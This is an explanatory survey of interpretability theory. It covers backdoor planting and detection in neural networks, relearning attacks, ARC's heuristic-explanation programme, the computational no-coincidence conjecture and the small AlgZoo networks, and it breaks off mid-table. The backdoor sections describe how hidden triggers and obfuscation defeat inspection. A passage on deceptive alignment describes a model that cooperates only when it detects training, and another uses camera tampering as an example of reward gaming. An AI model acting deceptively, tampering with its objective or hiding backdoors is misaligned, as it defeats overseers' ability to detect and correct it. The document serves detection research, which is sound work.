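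uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, give an example of the first problem. They took three published circuits, for completing a name, choosing a later year and describing a function's arguments, and looked for the inputs on which each circuit's output differed most from the full model's. The circuits for names and function descriptions failed to match the model even on harmless inputs.

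If an interpretability method misses structure in a trained network, the problem is not necessarily hard, because a weak method can fail on an easy problem too. Evidence for a complexity barrier would have to show that the work needed by the best available methods grows steeply with network size.

The greedy search by Hadad and colleagues sometimes found a provably smallest circuit, which is some evidence that hardness results don't always apply to trained networks. Those networks were small image classifiers, so the result may not extend to language models.

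### Relearning a behaviour from labelled examples

Hard cases can also be created deliberately. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, called triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection detects.

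A more recent result limits what someone can achieve through training examples alone. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a rule V that assigns each input x a 1 or 0. The model should produce a particular response exactly when V(x) = 1. A trainer draws m inputs from some distribution, labels them with V, and trains the model on the resulting sample S. V affects training only through the labels, so the architecture, starting weights and random choices do not depend on it.

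Let Train(S) be the resulting model, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M produces the response on input x and 0 otherwise. Suppose training succeeds, with an error rate of ε₁ on inputs where V is 1 and ε₀ on inputs where V is 0. Kaneko's lemma states that

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is then a polynomial-time learner for V that uses m examples, and its overall error is at most

ε₁·Pr[V = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V = 0].

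For example, if the model errs on 10% of the inputs where V is 1 and 2% of the others, and the two kinds are equally common, its overall error rate is 6%.

The proof is short. Training the model and checking its response both take polynomial time, and the procedure receives no information about V except the labels. It is therefore a learning algorithm, because it takes labelled examples and returns a way to predict the labels of new inputs, with exactly the same errors as the model.

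An observer with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and expect the same accuracy. This leaves two cases:

- If the rule is efficiently learnable, the observer can reconstruct it with no more examples than the trainer used.
- If the rule is not efficiently learnable, no polynomial-time training procedure can teach it reliably through labels.

Therefore, no rule can be easy to teach through labels but hard to relearn from them. Keeping part of the rule secret does not change this, because the secret can affect the weights only through the labels.

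Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. An easy rule depended on the number at one secret position, and a hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. For each rule, Kaneko trained one copy of a model to produce the response and another, representing the observer, to answer whether the rule held. The two copies started from the same weights and received equal numbers of examples. These are the scores on new inputs after training with 10,000 examples where the rule held, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

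| Model | Easy rule: trained model | Easy rule: observer | Hard rule: trained model | Hard rule: observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With only ten such examples, every score was close to chance. With more, the two scores for the easy rule improved together, while those for the hard rule stayed at chance. The models trained on the hard rule still scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised many labels without learning the rule.

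The hard rule is not necessarily hard for every algorithm. Kaneko explains that, with only 16 numbers, the relevant difficulty is that gradient-based training fails on the rule, much as it fails on parity. The experiment therefore shows that the trainer and the observer fail together when they use the same kind of method.

A second experiment used rules that required between one and ten conditions to hold at once. Kaneko tested six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples the trainer and the observer each needed to reduce error to 5%. The medians were either equal or one sample size apart, and the trainer never needed more than the observer. For three attacks from earlier research, the trained models scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 on average, and the observers scored 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

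### What relearning leaves unsolved

The observer needs labelled examples from the same distribution, and these may be hard to get. A trainer can choose a distribution in which half of the inputs satisfy the rule, but if only one ordinary input in a million does, an observer who collects ordinary inputs will need about a million to see one positive example.

Kaneko tested one way around this in the second experiment. The observer used an existing method to guess from the trained model which inputs might satisfy the rule, then labelled them by watching the model's response. For rules with one or two conditions, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight conditions, the observer needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach the target even after 10,000 examples. For these rules, the added difficulty came from obtaining the examples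 rather than from learning the rule.

The lemma also covers only reconstruction. An observer who has labelled examples knows there is something to reconstruct, whereas an auditor may have to find out whether a network has any hidden behaviour. Kaneko excludes this detection problem, along with finding a single trigger and removing the behaviour. The lemma also does not apply when someone changes the weights directly or influences training other than through the labels, so it does not contradict the result by Goldwasser and colleagues.

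Relearning also does not explain how the network works, because running the training procedure again produces another network that may be just as hard to interpret. A behaviour can be easy to learn from examples even when the smallest circuit that implements it is hard to find. So although Kaneko's lemma limits which behaviours training can produce from labels, it does not show that the hardness results for circuits are irrelevant to trained networks.

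### Learning and detecting

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to each input. A random input then becomes the trigger. The attacker must choose a second function that gives a different output from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other inputs.

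The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it before choosing f, the original and altered functions could be interchangeable, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computation, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the attacker's class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number d for which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs on some set of d inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

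The defender wins by relearning the function. Suppose d is 100 and the two functions differ on one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has less than a 20% chance of including any input on which they differ, so a learner trained on it will usually predict the original function's output on the suspicious input. If the prediction disagrees with the actual output, the input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, which reduces the overall chance of error to about 0.15% or less.

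The general version of this method takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class, the defender can use that algorithm instead and detect triggers efficiently.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove this with an artificial class of random functions, in a setting where every program can consult a shared random function. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no function that differs from the original on only a few inputs. Detection is therefore trivial, but no efficient algorithm can learn the class. The researchers do not have a natural example of such a class.

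Decision trees are a natural case in which detection is at least much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf k checks deep receives a fraction 2^−k of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more checks deep.

Suppose the original and altered trees disagree on at most a fraction 2^−60 of inputs. Any input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees gets the same two conflicting outputs as the trigger. If the trigger's leaves are at depths j and k, these inputs make up at least 2^−(j + k) of the total, so j + k must be at least 60. The trigger is a random input, so its depth is almost certainly below 30 in the original tree and therefore above 30 in the altered tree. The defender can flag any input that goes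 at least 30 questions deep, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

This method uses the way the tree computes its output, without learning what the tree does on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic. So a narrow question about a mechanism can be easy to answer without reconstructing the whole function.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no such defence can work for every function that a computer can evaluate quickly. If the attacker can choose any Boolean circuit of polynomial size, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This is because the attacker can obfuscate the circuit, rewriting it so that its behaviour stays the same but its workings become unreadable.

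They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, with weights that are hard to interpret even though nobody tried to hide anything. Their main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs of training and does not when those signs are missing.

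Relearning is a doubtful defence in that case. In the game, an attacker adds the bad behaviour to a clean function, so a learner trained on ordinary inputs can recover the clean version. But if training itself produced the deceptive behaviour, a similar training process might produce it again. A mechanistic defence could instead look for the part of the network that detects when it is being trained, but Christiano and colleagues have few examples of such defences.

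A developer has information the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a record of the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this information might be enough to detect the trigger even if the finished network is obfuscated.

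## Does every learned behaviour have an explanation that can be found efficiently?

A researcher given only a finished network has to search for its mechanisms from scratch, but its developer could have recorded how they formed during training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use training this way, building an explanation of a model alongside the model. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the plan rests on two bets: every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and good explanations of neural networks are tractable to find. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds.

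An explanation in this sense is a heuristic argument, which gives a good estimate of some quantity without proving that the estimate is correct. For example, mathematicians expect there to be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the primality of N and of N + 2 were roughly independent, about one number in (ln N)² would begin such a pair, which would give infinitely many pairs. Most mathematicians find this argument convincing, even though it assumes independence without proof.

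The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to create a formal language for such explanations, so that a program can check them and use them to make predictions. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes clear that these explanations need not be short or readable, so the limits that Rao and Suzuki and Wang proved do not rule them out.

### Searching for an explanation during training

In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano set out the case that finding explanations is tractable. If ARC had a formal definition of an explanation and a program that could score any proposed one, finding an explanation would be a search problem like training, with an objective that a computer can evaluate. The search might still be hard, but researchers could at least try gradient descent on it.

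The next step is to compare how long this search would take with how long training takes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Suppose any simple fact about its behaviour, such as the correlation between "happy" and "smile" in its text, has an explanation with at most 175 billion parameters. If developers had found the model by trying every setting of its parameters, trying every possible explanation would take no longer. If they had found it through a long series of small random changes, the same reasoning would apply to each change, as long as the explanation never needed a larger change than the model did. Christiano thinks it plausible that the argument extends to gradient descent, which is harder to analyse.

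An explanation can be larger than the system it explains. Christiano's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead. These rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity on the grid might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. There are 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many patterns of 250 cells as strings of 200 bits, so a search long enough to find the rules could still be far too short to find the pattern.

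The repair counts the compute needed to run the model as well as the compute needed to find it. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Suppose a model simulates a large grid from a random start, and activity at one place often follows activity at another because gliders travel between them. Gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if they are common, so a researcher who examines as many random cells as the model simulates should find them.

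Suppose each cell is equally likely to start alive or dead. A glider with an empty border takes up 25 cells, and any particular arrangement of 25 cells appears about once in 34 million positions, so a grid of a billion cells would start with about 30 copies. An exact arrangement of 250 cells would almost never appear by chance. It could matter only if the rules tended to produce it, and then a researcher who ran the grid would get it too.

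Christiano's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The glider example supports this for patterns that arise often in a random simulation, but a trained network may contain structures that would never arise by chance. For those structures, the conjecture depends on developing the explanation alongside the model during training. Christiano did not prove that this is possible, and reported only that ARC had not found a clear counterexample.

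The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues concern small circuits in a trained network, so they are not counterexamples either. ARC would accept an explanation of any size that predicts the behaviour well, and would use the history of training to find it.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

ARC needs explanations specific enough to distinguish different causes of the same behaviour. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because a person will be standing there, or because someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of one. An AI system that chose actions based on the predicted camera image would treat both cases the same way.

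Christiano calls explanation tractable if we can efficiently find an explanation specific enough to separate the two cases. He calls discrimination tractable if we can efficiently find any program that separates them, even one that explains nothing. If discrimination is intractable, developers could not train a tampering detector even with perfect labels, just as the models in Kaneko's experiments could not learn the hard rule from their labels.

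The hardest test case that Christiano has found comes from number theory. The Fermat primality test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random number a and computing the remainder when a^(n − 1) is divided by n. If n is prime and does not divide a, the remainder is always 1. For most composite numbers, trying a few random values of a usually produces a different remainder. With n = 15 and a = 2, for example, 2^14 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime.

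A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass anyway. The smallest is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17. If a shares no factor with 561, then a² leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, a^10 on division by 11, and a^16 on division by 17, because 3, 11 and 17 are prime. Since 560 = 2 · 280 = 10 · 56 = 16 · 35, a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by all three primes, and therefore also on division by 561.

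Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the same test for different reasons. A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, whereas 561 passes because of a coincidence among its three prime factors. Suppose a program uses the Fermat test to search for a large prime with some further property. If that property is rare among primes but common among Carmichael numbers, the program will probably return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for actions that lead to good camera images may find tampering instead if tampering is easier than the real task.

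One good discriminator in this case is the Miller–Rabin test, a stronger method that uses the intermediate steps of the same calculation. To compute 2^560, we can start from 2^35 and square four times. The remainders on division by 561 are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. So 67² leaves a remainder of 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560 (equivalent to −1). This cannot happen with a prime, because a prime that divides 67² − 1 = 66 · 68 must divide 66 or 68. Since 561 divides the product but neither number, it is composite.

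The Fermat calculation therefore already contained the evidence that 561 is composite. But someone inspecting it without knowing this fact about square roots would have no reason to single out 67. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test for centuries before they found efficient tests that also work on Carmichael numbers. Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into one of these automatically, and ARC would need a method that did so with about as much computation as it takes to learn the Fermat test.

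The existence of an efficient discriminator therefore does not show that anyone can derive it from the model, and ARC needs it both to exist and to be derivable. Christiano knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. He did not regard this as strong evidence that none exists, partly because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for examples. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out undetected tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that nobody has yet turned the hope of detecting wrong mechanisms into a well-defined conjecture.

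### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has stated its other bet, that explanations exist, more precisely. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's argument that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits of logic gates that can run backwards because every gate gives different outputs for different inputs.

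Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. The circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- whenever C has property P, V outputs 1 for at least one π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- when C is drawn at random, there is a 99% chance that V outputs 1 for no π of that length.

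The advice plays the role of an explanation, and V is the program that checks it.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these has a chance of 2^−n of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

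For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect roughly 1,000 of them to give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10^−445.

Even at this probability, some circuits of this size could have the property by chance, because there are far more than 10^445 of them. But as n grows, the estimated probability shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. For n = 20, the probability is about 10^−455,000, and ARC's suggested way of generating circuits gives fewer than 10^70,000 of them, so we would expect none to have the property by chance. Some do have it, however, such as the circuit that flips every bit, which turns n final zeros into n final ones. ARC's intuition is that every circuit with the property has a structure that someone can point out.

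V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n bits with no apparent structure. Only 2^n settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, so the chance that none of them gives an output ending in n zeros rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, so it may have to accept all of them on the grounds that they leave the first n bits alone. This is allowed because very few random circuits have this feature.

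### Why the conjecture is hard to settle

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of nearly all random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP = coNP would mean that every logical formula with no satisfying assignment has a short proof that none exists.

For any formula F on n bits, we can build a circuit that receives three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and copies them to its output, except that it flips every bit of z when F(x) is false. The circuit is reversible because x stays the same, so a second run undoes the first. If the input ends in n zeros, the output also ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) is true. The circuit therefore has property P exactly when no x satisfies F. (A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly says the condition is that F is satisfiable.) An algorithm that could confirm property P without ever making a mistake would therefore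 confirm that formulas are unsatisfiable.

ARC's researchers agree with most theorists that NP ≠ coNP, but they still believe the 99% version. Their reason, given in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, is that V only has to establish that a circuit looks unlike a random one in a way that might give it the property, not that it has the property. For example, V can accept any circuit with an unusual mixture of gates without investigating further.

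*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), whose author doubts the conjecture, shows that refuting it would be a major result, because it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. If NP = coNP, some V can verify property P perfectly, so the conjecture holds. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions that replace the 99% with a figure arbitrarily close to the highest possible. V's running time may grow very quickly as that figure rises.

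ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. No proof or refutation had appeared by early December 2026. An unconditional refutation would settle P versus NP, which is still open, but someone could still refute the conjecture under a stronger assumption, such as those used in cryptography.

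The evidence in favour is limited. ARC sampled small reversible circuits with property P and found that the reason they had it was obvious on inspection. This may not hold for large circuits. ARC also proved a similar principle for triangles in random networks. If there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability 1/100, the network has about a million triangles on average, and 10 million would be extremely unlikely by chance. For large enough networks, a verifier with too little time to count the triangles can still use a short hint to tell networks with such an excess from random ones. ARC regarded this setting as too simple to be informative and moved on to circuits.

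Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic in the discussion cites Wolfram's view that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. ARC replies that most such facts are not surprising enough to need one. Suppose it takes ten bits to specify a statement of some kind, and each has a 1% chance of being true. There are 1,024 such statements, so about ten will be true by chance. Wolfram's search for an automaton that dies out after exactly 50 steps is an example, since a search through enough rules was likely to find one. The conjecture covers only properties so improbable that chance would not produce even one example among all the circuits.

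The critic also points out that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. This is not a direct counterexample, because the advice in the conjecture does not have to be a proof. But any fixed system for checking heuristic arguments may have a similar problem, where some true statements have only astronomically long arguments, and ARC has no argument that rules this out.

### From circuits to random neural networks

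Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) move closer to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* by asking when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. The conjecture needs such a baseline because without it we can't say how unlikely a given property is.

A network behaves like a random function if its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson follow the correlation between two inputs through the layers of a wide network. The result depends on the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum. With their choice of weights, these sums follow a standard bell curve. If two sums are uncorrelated at one layer, their correlation at the next is

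(mean of σ)² / (mean of σ²).

This is zero only if σ averages to zero over the bell curve. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with 0, has a positive average, so uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32, after one more layer. Further layers make all inputs more alike, and the correlation approaches 1.

Subtracting the constant 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its average zero. Small correlations then shrink by about 27% per layer, so only about 0.2% of the original correlation remains after 20 layers. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations decay in this way for every nonlinear activation function with zero mean, including tanh, and do not disappear for any with a non-zero mean. The calculation ignores some effects of finite width. For most activation functions, these effects stay small only if the network's width grows exponentially with depth, so deep networks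 would have to be far wider than the ones developers use.

They propose a version of the conjecture for these networks, in which the rare property is that no input from a given set makes every output negative. They take no position on whether it is true. Their theorem is about untrained networks, so it provides a baseline for judging how surprising a trained network is, but it does not show that training produces an explanation.

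### What a refutation would show

Dunbar and Aaronson suggest that if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours create detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, they expect inscrutable circuits to be common enough to exist inside AI models. But a refutation would be weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because the conjecture requires V to handle every circuit with property P, and so fails if each possible V misses even a tiny number of them. These exceptions could be as artificial as the clique networks of Adolfi and colleagues, and training might never produce anything like them.

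The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the formal statement could also be false for a reason unrelated to explanations, but says that a refutation might still make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. Researchers with narrower aims would have less reason to change course, because finding a circuit for copying text or building a probe that detects one property does not require every surprising behaviour to have an explanation.

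Even if the conjecture were proved, the advice might exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose someone writes a circuit whose structure makes property P obvious, then obfuscates it using random choices. The advice can consist of the original circuit and those choices. V repeats the obfuscation, confirms that it produces the same obfuscated circuit, and checks the original for P. This explanation is short and easy to verify, but a researcher who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no efficient way to find it.

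The Alignment Research Center accepts that ordinary analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate a model's weights like this. It therefore plans to monitor training and record new structure as it enters the weights. This record would serve the same purpose as the original circuit and the random choices in the example. The approach might work for a developer who controls the whole training run, but not for an outside auditor who has only the weights.

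The advice that V accepts might also not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. Even a proof of the conjecture might therefore provide little evidence about whether neural networks have the kind of explanation that ARC wants.

### Facts with no explanation inside the network

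Some objections to ARC's plan do not depend on the conjecture. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) recommended a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Matolcsi doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a simple explanation. One difficult case is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it.

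Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The two names go together because of United States history, not because of anything in the network, so an explanation of the network has to take the pairing as given. But if an explanation can take some facts as given, it could also assume that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. It would then provide no evidence about whether the model is deceptive. Matolcsi saw no principled way to allow the first assumption and rule out the second.

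A related difficulty, which Matolcsi calls capacity allocation, is deciding where to direct effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned that gravity causes both. A method that rewards deeper explanations might try to rediscover Newton's theory, which could take far more computation than training did, and run out before it examined the parts of the model relevant to deception. Limiting the method to explaining what the model "knows" requires a definition of what a network knows, which ARC did not have.

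Other explanations depend on things outside the model. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success must include the fact that Python works. If it hires people, the explanation may also have to include their competence and their willingness to do the job. Such explanations are often reasonable, but one that includes only "the system is competent and its goal is a good camera image" fits honest work and tampering equally well.

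Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plans had changed since Matolcsi left. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and to take facts as given only when they describe data from an unknown source. In chess, for example, ARC would want to calculate how much losing the queen reduces a program's chance of winning against a given opponent, rather than accept the queen's value as a brute fact. It would want this calculation to be more accurate than an estimate from playing out many games.

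This also gives Christiano an answer about good behaviour. A model's good behaviour is a fact about its computation, so an explanation has to derive it from the weights and facts about the inputs. Someone could instead treat it as a fact about the inputs, by assuming that the world supplies only prompts on which this model behaves well, but stating that assumption takes about as much information as describing the model itself. A method that prefers simple assumptions would therefore reject it, though it would still accept the assumption that "Obama" follows "Barack".

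Christiano thinks ARC may no longer need capacity allocation when explaining the model itself. ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation. A network with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of roughly the same size, covering all the structure the network learned. π would leave out details without structure. The estimator would compute those when asked, and a larger m would make the answer more accurate. A very specific question might also need extra advice, roughly as long as the question.

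The replies narrow the disagreement but don't fully settle it. ARC must still decide which facts about the outside world to include, and Christiano accepts that this is a capacity question. He proposes learning whatever facts are needed to predict the model's performance on its training data, since training could not have taught the model anything more. ARC has not tested this, because it first wants to explain networks in settings where no outside facts are needed. The new plan is easier to test than the old one, since ARC could no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess program by calling what it missed an empirical regularity. Christiano concedes that the plan is also more ambitious, because ARC now has to account for all the structure in a network.

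Matolcsi put the full agenda's chance of success close to zero, and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He adds that if the technical bet is wrong, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. ARC had not yet explained even the simplest networks it had tried, including the small ones in its AlgZoo collection.

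## Why does a network with 432 parameters still resist full explanation?

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not fully understood one with 432 despite substantial effort. This failure can't be blamed on size, as a failure to explain a language model can be. Language models do these tasks easily, so ARC considers understanding such small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large one.

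### Two measures of understanding

ARC has a stricter standard for a complete explanation than most circuit researchers do. The explanation must yield a good mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy, or some other average, deduced from the weights rather than from sampled runs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 for every string of n bits, and a rough argument suggests that the average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only the inputs it has checked, so it answers 100/2^n. To answer 1, it needs a reason to expect the same output from the other inputs.

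Some mechanistic estimates are useless. If a network chooses between ten positions, we can estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore compares an estimate's error with the error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is p, the typical error after N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). For the 432-parameter network, which is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Sampling is hard to beat here because one run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can finish all 10,000 in a fraction of a second.

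The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well. For every architecture M, there should be an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights an explanation π no longer than about the length of θ. For every tolerance ε, G must be mechanistic, must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and must satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

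The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have after 1/ε² runs. The input has two parts, c and x, because if there were only one average to estimate, π could simply contain it. Instead, G must estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and a short explanation can't list the answer for every c. In a second version of the principle, a program must also find π in about the time training takes.

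ARC asks estimators only to match sampling because some behaviour has no pattern to exploit. Suppose a network's output depends on ten input bits, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits look random. Even an estimator designed around this fact has to check the settings one at a time, which is only slightly better than sampling.

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, sets a stricter standard. It adds up, in bits, the "just so" facts an explanation relies on and the surprise that remains in the behaviour once we have the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR adds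 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each output now carries log₂(4/3) bits of surprise, and the total falls to about 107 bits. The two halves of the circuit that feed this gate always give opposite outputs, so one of them is always TRUE. Checking this gate by gate adds another 22 bits but removes all the remaining surprise, so the total falls to 23 bits.

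ARC counts a network as fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. If training in effect picked one network out of 2^40, an explanation with 40 bits of surprise is as good as we should expect. A lookup table is good enough for memorised facts if no other explanation has less surprise, so the standard does not require an elegant explanation for every behaviour.

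### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers, drawn at random from a standard bell curve, and report the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. If h is the list of neuron values and x is the next number, the new values are

ReLU(W_hh·h + W_hi·x),

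where W_hh and W_hi contain weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer.

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers read | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

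With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network led to a hand-built version that is always right. After this version reads both numbers, one neuron holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the other holds x₀ − x₁ if that is positive. Whichever neuron is active shows which number is smaller.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Let Δ be its score for the second position minus its score for the first. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. The answer should switch exactly on the line x₀ = x₁. In four of the wedges, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the line, and there a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the network's boundary slightly, so it gets the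 inputs between the boundary and the line wrong. These inputs make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. Its total surprise was also low, at 40 bits. ARC counted 14 bits for the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four, 4 bits for comparing the coefficients in four wedges, and 11 bits for each of two close matches. The 40 bits plausibly equal the amount of optimisation that went into the network.

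The 32-parameter network already has too many regions for checking each one to count as a good explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matches sampling, but ARC is less sure that its understanding is complete. ARC also built a better version of the network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

### Running maximums in the 432-parameter network

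In the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive little input from the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For the numbers 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 2.0, they behave like this:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
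|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

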